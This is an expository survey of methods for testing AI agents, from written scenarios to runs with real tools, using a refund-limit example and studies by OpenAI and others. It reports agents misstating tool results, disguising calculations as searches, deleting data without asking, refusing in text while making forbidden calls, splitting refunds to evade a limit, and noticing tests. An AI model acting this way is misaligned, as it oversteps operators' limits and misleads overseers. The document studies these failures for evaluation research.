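# Testing a language model's reasoning in a simulated context and testing a deployed agent with real tools

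## The two kinds of test and the steps between them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file or issuing a payment. Companies and researchers test agents to learn whether they do their work and stay within the limits an operator has set. One way is to write out a situation, give it to the language model as text, and judge what the model writes in reply. The other is to run the whole agent, with its software, permissions and working tools, and then inspect what it did. Written situations are cheap and easy to repeat, and they put nothing outside the test at risk. Full runs cost more and carry some danger, but they include the parts of the agent that a written situation leaves out. Those parts determine how far a result from one kind of test holds for the other.

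Suppose an online shop lets its customer-service agent refund up to $100 on its own authority and requires it to send larger requests to a human colleague. A customer writes to ask for $250 back.

### The agent loop

A language model can only take in tokens, which are whole numbers standing for pieces of text, and produce more tokens. To let it act, a developer adds tools, which are functions that ordinary software can run, and a harness, which is the software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, manages memory and determines when to stop. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named function with given arguments, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. As Anthropic writes in its developer documentation, "The model can't run your code", so the application runs each call and returns the result to the model, which then continues.

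*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness puts the user's message into a longer prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message with no call. One user message can lead to hundreds of calls. Each round lengthens the prompt, and the model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so the harness eventually replaces the history with a shorter version. Much of the agent's work may be in the files it changed, with only a line or two about it in the final message.

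"The agent" therefore always means more than the model. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building such tests ("eval" is short for evaluation), evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Measuring how much each contributes to a success or failure takes separate experiments.

### One tool call through MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an application find and call tools on separate servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* lists three parties. The host is the AI application, including its harness. The server is a program that offers tools. The client is a component inside the host that carries messages between the host and a server, and the host has one client for each server.

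The language model is not on that list. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes an MCP server through which language models fly drones, and states that "The model itself never speaks MCP". (MAVLink is the common messaging standard for drones. The paper notes that MCP came from Anthropic in 2024 and passed to a Linux Foundation body in 2025.) The sequence for the refund is as follows:

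1. The client sends the shop's server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a tool schema for each tool, which consists of its name, a description in plain language and its parameters. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, the list may vary with the caller's authorization. An agent without refund rights might never receive the schema for `issue_refund`.
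2. The host rewrites the list for the model, because the company that serves the model has a format of its own. In Codex, as Bolin shows, a weather tool from an MCP server turns into an ordinary function definition, in the same list as the built-in tool for shell commands. The definitions then become text. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes an interface that builds a special system prompt out of them, and in the format that OpenAI uses for its open-weight models they appear as short type declarations with comments. Ramos Silva and Burke had 98 tools to describe, which took about 22,000 tokens in every request.
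3. The model emits a tool call. This is a run of tokens that names `issue_refund` and gives the order number and the figure 250. A parser turns the tokens back into a structured request.
4. The host intercepts the request, and its client sends a `tools/call` message to the server. The host can also pause here and ask a person to approve. The specification recommends that a human always have the power to deny a call.
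5. The server checks the call and either runs it or refuses. A refusal on business grounds travels back as a normal result with an error flag and some text, perhaps "refunds above $100 need approval".
6. The host appends the reply to the model's input, and the model produces its next output, which might be an apology, a smaller refund or another attempt.

Descriptions of the protocol from before summer 2026 begin with an extra exchange, in which client and server set up a session. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed this exchange (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into its later calls. In its announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the project prefers this to state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the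 identifier. This also lets a tester write down more of the agent's situation as text, although an identifier in a written test doesn't refer to any stored data.

The host determines how much of the tools' descriptions and output goes into the model's input. MCP standardises the interface to the tools but leaves this open, as Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*. In the usual design, everything goes in. In a newer one, the model writes a single program that calls the tools inside an isolated environment, and only the final result comes back. A refund agent of this kind could look up the order, compare the amounts and issue the refund without any of the intermediate replies passing through the model. To reconstruct a deployed model's input, the tester therefore needs to know the harness as well as the server's tool list.

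### The same tokens without the machinery

If a model takes in only tokens, a written test can in principle give it exactly the input it would receive in deployment when the customer asks for $250. With the same model, settings and tokens, the next output comes from the same distribution. Whether a real payment server is behind the tool schema doesn't affect the output, because that information could reach the model only through tokens. This argument for testing with written situations seems sound in theory.

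Such a test lacks the software that produces the model's input and handles its output. Bolin explains that before a Codex user types anything, the harness has put together a description of the sandbox (an isolated computer environment in which real software runs without reaching outside systems), instructions from several files, and a note on the working directory. OpenAI's server then fixes the order of the opening items and controls the system message. A tester who makes up a situation by hand is unlikely to match all of this. An invented history is even harder to get right, because Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it in encrypted form, which a tester could replay from a recorded run but could hardly write from scratch.

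In the drone study, for example, some failures on missions with several legs began in the tools' replies. The tools reported on the mission as a whole, but the software behind them tracked only single legs, and the models acted on those reports. Someone writing the same situation as a test would probably have written an accurate status message, and the test would not have revealed the fault.

Deployment also requires a system that carries out the model's output. A written test ends when the model writes a call to pay $250. In deployment, that call leads to a payment, a refusal by the server or a question to a supervisor, and the model's next input depends on which of these happens.

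### Definitions, and other people's names for them

A context-mode test gives the model a situation as input and judges its output, without connecting any real tools. A protocol-level test runs the complete agent against working tool servers and judges its actions and their effects.

The terms "context-mode testing" and "protocol-level testing" are not a standard pair, and published work divides the field differently. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest distinction, between testing at the level of the large language model (LLM) and testing at the level of the agent. LLM-level testing examines a model's responses to controlled inputs, which may include a conversation history or recorded tool results. Agent-level testing examines the complete system, including the harness, while it carries out a task. LLM-level testing is close to context-mode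 testing. Agent-level testing is wider than protocol-level testing, because it requires the complete agent but lets the tester control the feedback from the agent's surroundings, so the tools need not be real.

The paper argues that tests of a model can inform the evaluation of an agent but cannot establish how every agent built on that model will behave. In one of its examples, a harness loses or shortens a failed tool result before the agent writes its report, and the model may then report a false success in good faith. This is a vision paper without experiments, and it lists as future work the paired studies that would show whether faults found in controlled model tests recur when the agent runs.

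*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to examining an engine and testing an agent to judging the whole car under various driving conditions. The survey also separates static evaluation, with fixed inputs, from interactive evaluation, in which the agent engages with users. Anthropic's guide separates single-turn from multi-turn evaluations. Neither distinction matches the one between simulated and real tools, since a multi-turn test may run entirely on invented tool replies and a single call may go to a live server. Two published results under the same label can therefore come from quite different set-ups.

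### From a question to a live account

Between a question on paper and a deployed agent lie several intermediate arrangements, and five steps cover most of what testers do.

| Step | Form of output | Source of tool replies | Harness | Permissions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered in words | Text | None, or a description in the prompt | None | Described in the prompt | None |
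| Tool call requested but not run | A tool call or text | Earlier replies, recorded or invented; none to the new call | None, or a copy of its input | Described in the prompt or schema | None |
| Simulated tools | Calls and text over many rounds | Recorded replies, simple code or another language model | The tester's own loop or the agent's harness | Whatever the stand-in imitates | Changes to pretend records |
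| Real software in a sandbox | Calls and text over many rounds | Working servers with test data | The agent's harness | Real checks, test credentials | Real changes inside the sandbox |
| Deployed agent on live services | Calls and text over many rounds | Live services | The agent's harness | Production credentials | Money moves, customers notice |

Tests with simulated tools count as context-mode, and tests with real software in a sandbox count as protocol-level. The distinction is slightly less clear when a tester connects the agent's full harness to stand-in tools, because the test then includes half of what a context-mode test normally lacks.

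In a test that only asks a question, the tester gives the model the shop's policy and the customer's message and asks how the agent should respond. The result is a paragraph of text in which the model either declines, explains the limit and offers to pass the case on, or agrees to pay. A person or another model grades it. A good answer shows that the model can apply the rule when asked about it.

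In the next arrangement, the input contains the schema for `issue_refund`, and the test records the call if the model makes one. A program can read the amount from the call, but it has to check the values as well as the form. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that a syntax check can miss wrong or made-up arguments. An `issue_refund` call with 250 in the amount field is syntactically valid whether or not 250 is the right amount. This kind of test also can't be used to check whether the order number in the call exists, because that requires a system with orders in it.

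Simulated tools let a test continue past the model's first call. For example, a simulated tool can reply that a refund exceeds the limit, and the test then records what the model does next. The model might issue refunds of $100, $100 and $50. Each is within the limit, but the customer receives $250 in total. A test that stopped after the first of these refunds would have recorded only a compliant refund of $100.

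The tester has to settle beforehand whether the shop meant $100 per call, per order or per customer, because that determines whether the agent has broken the rule. Anthropic describes a related case from τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer conversations, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. The benchmark counted the attempt as a failure, but Anthropic thought the solution was better for the user than the expected one.

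In a sandbox, the tester runs the shop's actual server software on a copy of its database, with a test account for payments. The tester can then use a state check, which scores a run by inspecting files, records or accounts afterwards instead of relying on what the agent says about them. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The guide also outlines a refund task that is almost the same as the shop's. The agent must verify the customer's identity and call a refund tool with an amount of at most 100, and afterwards the records must show a processed refund and a resolved ticket. For the customer who wants $250, the records should instead show no refunds above the limit and a ticket waiting for a human.

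A state check also misses attempts that the server blocks. If the model called for $250 and the server refused, the accounts look the same as if the model had never tried. Only the trajectory, the full record of one run with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool replies in order, distinguishes the two cases. The drone study reports that no aircraft left its permitted zone in 110 trials built around violations of that zone. This result reflects the models and the server's safety checks together, so it doesn't measure the models' restraint alone. A context-mode test errs in the opposite direction, because it would mark the call for $250 as a failure even where the shop could not have lost any money.

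If the shop's $100 limit appears only in the model's instructions, the model's restraint is the only safeguard, and a context-mode test examines the right thing. If the server also enforces the limit, somebody has to check that it does. The specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but it cannot include a particular shop's $100 limit. Ramos Silva and Burke cite an experiment with 675 tool calls written by five models, in which MCP's schema validation on its own rejected none of 138 attempts at capability escalation (roughly, asking for more than the caller may have).

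The sandbox also needs to cover the tools that could affect real systems. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. If a tester runs an agent in such a harness and leaves it connected to the real payment server, the test is live even if the tester intended a simulation.

Tests on live services record what no copy of the shop contains, such as the payment company's own checks, a customer's angry reply, and whether a colleague picks up the ticket. They can also cause real harm, which is one reason testers take so few measurements there. Ramos Silva and Burke ran over 1,000 flights in simulation, with eleven models and real autopilot software. They then used the same server, unmodified, with three physical quadcopters, and models from five providers flew a new mission. All ten of those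 physical flights succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of one in five or somewhat higher.

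## Testing a model in a fixed context

A test in a fixed context avoids the cost and danger of live trials. The tester freezes the agent's situation at one moment, gives it to the model as text, and records only the model's next output. Everything before that moment comes from a script or the log of an earlier run, and nothing runs after the model's output.

### The procedure, worked on the refund

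Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent checks for a colleague's approval before paying out more than $100. The test has five steps.

1. Choose one decision point. Here it is the moment after the agent has looked up the customer's ticket and before it acts on it. The model then has everything it needs to decide correctly, and a mistake would cost money at the very next step.
2. Assemble the input. It contains the system prompt with the $100 rule, the schemas of all the agent's tools, the customer's request for $250, the earlier call that looked up the ticket, and the reply to that call. The best source is a log of what the harness sent in a real run.
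3. Change one element. The tester makes a second copy that differs in a single field of the tool reply. In one copy the field `manager_approval` has the value `granted`, and in the other it has the value `pending`. The rest matches to the character. The tester also has to check that nothing else in the input contradicts the new value, such as a note in which the manager signs off.
4. Sample the next output many times from each copy, perhaps 200, with the deployed agent's settings.
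5. Score the outputs. A program reads the tool name and the amount, and sorts each output into a refund above $100, a smaller refund, a transfer to a human, or a reply without a call. It scores text and calls separately, since a model can refuse in words and still make the call.

Suppose the model calls for the $250 refund in 190 of the 200 samples with approval and in 14 of the 200 without it. Only the approval field differs between the two copies, so it must account for the gap, apart from sampling noise. The failure rate without approval is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 11%. The approved copy is there to catch an agent that hands every large refund to a human, which would score perfectly on the pending copy but be useless to the shop.

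All 400 samples concern one customer and one wording, though. Taking more samples reduces the uncertainty about this pair but provides little evidence about refunds in general. To test refunds more broadly, the tester needs many pairs with different amounts, orders and customers, and can take fewer samples of each.

### What a frozen history gains and loses

In full runs, two models rarely face the same situation for long, because their paths separate at the first action on which they differ. A fixed context holds the situation still, so the tester can compare a new model with an old one on exactly the same input. (If the models come from different companies, the tool schemas reach them in different formats, and only the content is the same.)

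A tester who has the model's weights can read the probability that the network computes for every possible next token, instead of estimating it from samples. The tester can also record the activations, the internal values the network computes on the way to its output, and compare them between the two copies of the input. Companies that serve models over the internet usually reveal few of the probabilities and none of the activations.

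A fixed-context test can't show an agent's later steps, including how it recovers from an error. After a server rejects a wrong order number, one agent might look up the right one and another might guess, but the test gives both the same score. Long conversations pose a similar problem because some failures may only emerge over many exchanges, as OpenAI explains in its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies the model). OpenAI therefore adds conversations in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's answers. It also does this because its older tests had stopped showing improvement in some areas.

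The model under test also did not produce the earlier turns that the input attributes to it. A more cautious model might have passed the refund to a human before opening the ticket. A test that begins after the lookup would then measure how that model behaves in a situation it wouldn't have reached.

### One tool reply changed in a retail benchmark

*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) applied the paired design to faulty tool replies. It used the retail part of τ²-bench, which has 114 customer-service tasks and 16 tools. It distinguished incomplete replies, which are missing data because a call failed or the reply was cut short, from inconsistent replies, which look normal but conflict with something else the agent has seen. An agent should usually retry after an incomplete reply and check another source after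 an inconsistent one.

Each task in the benchmark comes with a reference sequence of actions. Xu and colleagues replayed that sequence against the benchmark's own database until it reached an order lookup partway through the task. They then prepared up to four versions of the lookup's reply:

- the true reply;
- the error message that the system gives when a call fails;
- the true record with a false order status, chosen from the seven legal values;
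- the true record with a payment-method identifier that is well formed but does not belong to the customer.

Only 53 of the 114 tasks had a suitable lookup and met the other conditions, such as replaying without error. Some records lacked a field to falsify, which left 46 cases with a false status and 37 with a false identifier. Together with 53 true replies and 53 error messages, these made 189 decision points.

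At each point the model, the open-weight Qwen3-8B, could call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer, giving 17 possible actions. Xu and colleagues read the probability that the next output would begin a tool call directly from the model, without sampling. They divided this probability among the tools according to the probabilities of their names and assigned the rest to the reply. From the 17 resulting probabilities πⱼ they computed the entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, which is zero when one action has probability 1 and reaches its maximum of log 17, or about 2.83, when all actions are equally likely.

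They also measured how improbable the tool reply was under the model. For a reply x of |x| tokens in a context c, this surprisal is S(x | c) = −(1/|x|) log P(x | c). They computed it once with only the tool schema as context and once with the full history, and took the difference. A false value that fits the schema should have high surprisal only when the context includes the history.

After a true reply, the model was nearly certain of its next action, with a median entropy of about 0.005. In 31 of the 53 tasks, it had almost no uncertainty for a faulty reply to shift, so the researchers looked mainly at the others. In those, the error message changed the most probable action in 15 of 22 cases, the false status in 6 of 20, and the false payment identifier in none of 16.

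The direction of the changes matters more for safety. Xu and colleagues continued the replay for a few calls after the faulty reply and counted every change of the leading action. After an error message, 16 of 28 changes were to a tool that rereads the current state, usually by repeating the failed lookup. After a false status, none of the 15 changes were to such a tool, and 9 were to one that alters records. A shop should therefore probably worry more about a ticket system that wrongly reports an approval than about one that is down.

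Surprisal was a poor warning sign of this. The false identifier raised the gap between the two surprisals in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct identifier appeared earlier in the history, and in none of the six cases where it was absent from the earlier history. The false status, which did redirect the model, produced no clear signal, because recognising it as false often required reasoning from the shop's policy.

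The counts are small and come from one small model and one kind of lookup. The method also measures probabilities at the next token, so the model can't write out any reasoning before it acts. A model that reasons first might identify the false status, or might produce a rationale for accepting it. Testing this would require sampling, because the probability of a call would depend on the reasoning before it.

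The study also shows that a replayed history soon departs from what the model would have done itself. In a third to a half of the tasks, the reference action was no longer the model's first choice two calls after the lookup, even when every reply had been true. Xu and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether the model would have completed the tasks.

### Real conversations, answered by a new model

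OpenAI uses fixed contexts to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The histories come from real users, and only the model changes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe this method, which they call deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The developer draws a uniform sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model and deletes everything after each sampled message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts the known kinds. The share of replies in each category is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the developer runs the same grader on its real traffic and checks each forecast against the observed rate.

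The refund agent's owner could do this with last month's tickets. This would measure the rate of improper refunds across ordinary customers but, unlike the pair of tickets, would not isolate the cause.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from Codex and from developers' own applications. The 20 categories of misbehaviour are 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hateful text, and 9 kinds of misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The grader judges only the final reply in each conversation.

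In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for Challenging Prompts, a standard test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The two methods could be compared on only nine kinds of disallowed content. Three releases gave 27 changes in those categories, and in 13 of them the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The percentages are based on those 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the percentages without the number of cases.

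Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. The set had recorded no failures there for any model, so its prediction was no change, which the researchers scored as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was right on 20 and Challenging Prompts on 16. The simulation's advantage is therefore less certain than the percentages suggest. Williams and colleagues also report 84% for the simulation on large changes across all 20 categories, but there is no comparison with Challenging Prompts for that figure.

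The method also forecasts the rates themselves, which tests made of difficult prompts can't do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

### Where the forecasts failed

A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Before GPT-5.4 came out, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this baseline. They scored each forecast by its average negative log-likelihood, which for a forecast p and K cases in N replies is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p-value 0.66), so the result did not support the hypothesis. They also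 used a simpler measure, how many times too high or too low a forecast was. By that measure, the simulation came closer than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most needs forecasts for categories that change this much, but doesn't know beforehand which ones they will be.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

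| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

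The simulation predicted a threefold rise in invented tool results, which the simple baseline missed entirely. But the simulation was wrong by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. It predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that "Errors of this size limit the reliance one can place on our pipeline".

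To find the source of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because these histories match the real ones, any remaining difference from the observed rate must come from how the test generates and measures replies. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one serving real users, which they say they have since fixed. For ordinary chat, then, using histories from the previous model seems to do limited harm, but an imperfect copy of the surrounding software can make a forecast badly wrong. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments, though this result is for average traffic and may not hold for long, difficult conversations.

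Calculator hacking is also the only new problem the method has found. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit found it when they later simulated that release. The audit used only information available before the launch, but finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that it would find others. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

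### Simulated tools for a coding agent

The forecasts above concern chat, where many replies need no tools. A coding agent uses tools throughout its work, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' results. The beginning of the task is still fixed, but the candidate model can now make many tool calls instead of producing a single output.

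They tried this on about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI's own employees, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate and GPT-5.4 as the tool simulator. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could answer an identical call with the recorded result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could execute commands that needed no outside service;
- a searchable collection of calls and replies from other conversations;
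- read-only access to network services.

In the realism test, another copy of GPT-5.4 received the shared beginning and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The result is impressive but supports a narrower claim than "indistinguishable". The same model served as simulator and judge, and the team tuned the prompts for both roles over eight rounds. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated run won 42% of the time. The recording of the original run also helps less when the new model takes a very different path, even though unfamiliar behaviour is what developers most want to discover.

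A better check is to compare rates of misbehaviour in simulation and in real use. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex work with simulated tools, the rates were just about within the error bars of those in real use, according to OpenAI. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously overreached more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then monitored the model's real internal use and found increases of similar size, though the absolute rates were still low.

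### Whether the contexts look like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Real conversations should give it fewer clues. To check this, Williams and colleagues showed complete records to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of records from six groups of standard tests. Much of that gap came from obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

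They also searched the reasoning the model wrote while working on the task. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of a model's own aims). A broader measure, called metagaming, counts any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model. The metagaming rate was 0.12% in real use, 0.076% in simulation, and between 0.84% and 76% in the standard tests.

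Both kinds of remark were somewhat rarer in simulation than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the difference to tool errors and other surprises, which prompt such remarks and occur less often in the simulation without invented tool replies. The histories in this experiment also came from GPT-5.2's own deployment, so the model was not reading another model's turns as its own. OpenAI again found very little metagaming when GPT-5.6 Sol continued conversations begun by GPT-5.5.

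### A developer's test of its own method

All the authors work at OpenAI, and the conversations, unreleased models and sampling software are private. OpenAI's models are also the graders. If a grader fails to detect a misbehaviour, it would be missing from both the forecast and the observed rate, so the two could agree while both were too low.

Registering the forecasts in advance offers some protection. Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the pipeline and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected two errors in the baselines, each of which had favoured their method. In the comparison with Challenging Prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April forecasts and 0.047 after the corrections. They publish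 all three and state that the last does not count as confirmation. GPT-5.5 has no comparable check because OpenAI had since changed the pipeline so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible.

Outsiders can repeat part of the work with public data. The researchers ran the same procedure on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use the method to rank common failures roughly by frequency. WildChat contains only chat, so the result doesn't extend to agents with tools.

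## Asking for words or for a tool call

Even for the same situation, a test's result depends on what the model has to produce. For the customer who wants $250 back, the output can be a prediction of what the agent would do, a reply in text, or a call to `issue_refund`. A model that gives the right answer in one form often gives the wrong one in another.

### The argument against questionnaires

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that asking a model about hypothetical situations is a poor way to learn how an agent will behave. By a questionnaire they mean a test that gives the model a short description, usually with a list of possible answers, and treats the choice as evidence of a broad tendency such as safety. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, makes the model a babysitter who can either expose the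 child to something potentially lethal or keep it safe and entertained. Their argument doesn't depend on items as crude as this one. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A questionnaire measures a tendency only if the answers go together with the corresponding behaviour. People who score high on an extraversion questionnaire should also act in a more extraverted way. Psychologists call this construct validity.
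2. Agents can cause harm more directly than chatbots, so the behaviour that matters most is that of the model inside a harness. The answers therefore have to carry over from the model alone to the agent, and from the situations in the test to those the agent will meet.
3. A model filling in a questionnaire and an agent at work differ in their inputs, their possible outputs, their interaction with their surroundings and their internal processing.
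4. Differences of each kind are known to change behaviour. Nobody should assume that the answers carry over without direct evidence, and the evidence so far suggests that they don't.

Their example of the difference in inputs is a model about to be replaced. The questionnaire states that the model's weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. The agent would instead receive a stream of messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files, and a cheerful email announcing that the company will switch to a new model version the next day. It would have to work out that it is the model being replaced, and nobody would suggest that it copy itself.

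The first two steps seem right, although agent tests also have to generalise from the situations they include to those they leave out. The third is true of questionnaires, but a tester can remove most of these differences without connecting a real tool. The tester can use a recorded input from the harness to include the clutter, a tool schema to give the model its real choice of actions, and simulated tools to provide the interaction. The argument is therefore much stronger against short descriptions and ready-made answers than against context-mode tests in general.

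The evidence for the fourth step is uneven. Some of it shows that agents can do more, but not that they are more inclined to break a rule. In one experiment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9% correctly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also point out that models change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning does not. This weakens a questionnaire, but it equally weakens an agent test that uses only one wording.

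The most relevant studies compare the same model in chat and as an agent. In several, models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. In another, ordinary safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question empirically open.

### The best reply for the questionnaire

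Anyone who defends testing a model by asking what it would do needs a reason to expect that its answers carry over to its actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider two. The first is that the model may process a description of a situation in the same way as the situation itself. This is hard to believe of models that can often recognise an evaluation and whose answers shift with small changes of wording. The second is that the model may predict its own behaviour, in which case the prediction has to be correct and the model has to report it truthfully.

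Both conditions are hard to meet. A model's original training data contains no record of that model's behaviour, because the model did not exist yet. Experiments have found some self-knowledge in models. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code could describe this tendency without being trained to do so. But it is much harder for a model to predict its actions inside an unspecified harness from a description of three or four sentences. Even a model that knows what it would do may still give the answer its audience would like.

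A better reply, which requires neither of these explanations, is that a questionnaire is useful if its scores rise and fall with the agents' behaviour, whatever the cause. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young set this position aside because it offers no hypothesis about why the answers would be informative. However, their own standard for a valid test is a correlation with behaviour, and researchers can establish a correlation without knowing the mechanism, though relying on it for a new kind of model is riskier when the mechanism is unknown. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that someone could show such a correlation, and suggest training models to misbehave in a known way and checking that the test detects them across different harnesses and situations. They also think well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chat.

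Research on people gives a little support to written tests. One study found that hypothetical moral choices diverged more from real ones when subjects had less information about the context. If models are similar, their responses to a detailed scenario should predict their actions better than their responses to a sketch, which is a reason to improve the description before abandoning written tests. However, another study found that answers to trolley-type dilemmas did not predict real decisions.

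So the dispute comes down to how well a model's words predict its calls, which is something researchers can measure.

### A refusal and a forbidden call in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse a request in text also refrain from taking the action. They gave six models current in early 2026 a set of tools in each of six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each domain had seven scenarios in which a user asked for something forbidden, usually with some manipulation, and two in which the request was legitimate. The simulated tools returned all their data regardless of the query, including invented personal details that a program could search for.

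Every scenario ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use the available tools to help. The safety prompt also told the model to check its authorisation first and to explain any refusal instead of making the call. The tool-encouraging prompt told it to call the relevant tools before responding. Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the wording of the request and whether a program monitored or blocked the calls. With three repetitions, this produced 17,420 usable runs and cost about $120 in fees.

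Programs did the scoring. One checked each call against the domain's list of forbidden actions, and another searched the model's final message for a refusal and for the personal details. Each run then has one of four outcomes:

- the model makes no forbidden call;
- it makes a forbidden call, but its final text refuses and contains no personal details, which is the gap in the title;
- it makes a forbidden call and the personal details appear in its text;
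- it makes a forbidden call, with neither a refusal nor personal details in the text.

These are the rates in the forbidden scenarios under the tool-encouraging prompt, as percentages of about 750 runs per model. The last column is the remainder.

| Model | No forbidden call | Forbidden call, text refuses | Forbidden call, details in text | Forbidden call, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
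| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 28 | 54 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24 | 8 | 55 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50 | 1 | 23 | 26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 9 | 48 | 18 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15 | 8 | 62 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 refused in its final text, without revealing personal details, in 266 of these runs. In 211 of those 266 it had also made a forbidden call, a conditional rate of 79.3%. A supervisor who read only the final messages and took every refusal as a sign of safety would have misjudged about four in five of the runs with refusals. Runs that combined a refusal in text with a forbidden call made up 28% of all runs with this model and prompt.

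This figure is the most extreme in the study, though. Under the same prompt, the conditional rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. Under the safety prompt, it ranged from 1.0% to 31.3%. All six models still had runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call with that prompt, 219 in total, so the combination doesn't depend on a prompt that pushes the model towards its tools.

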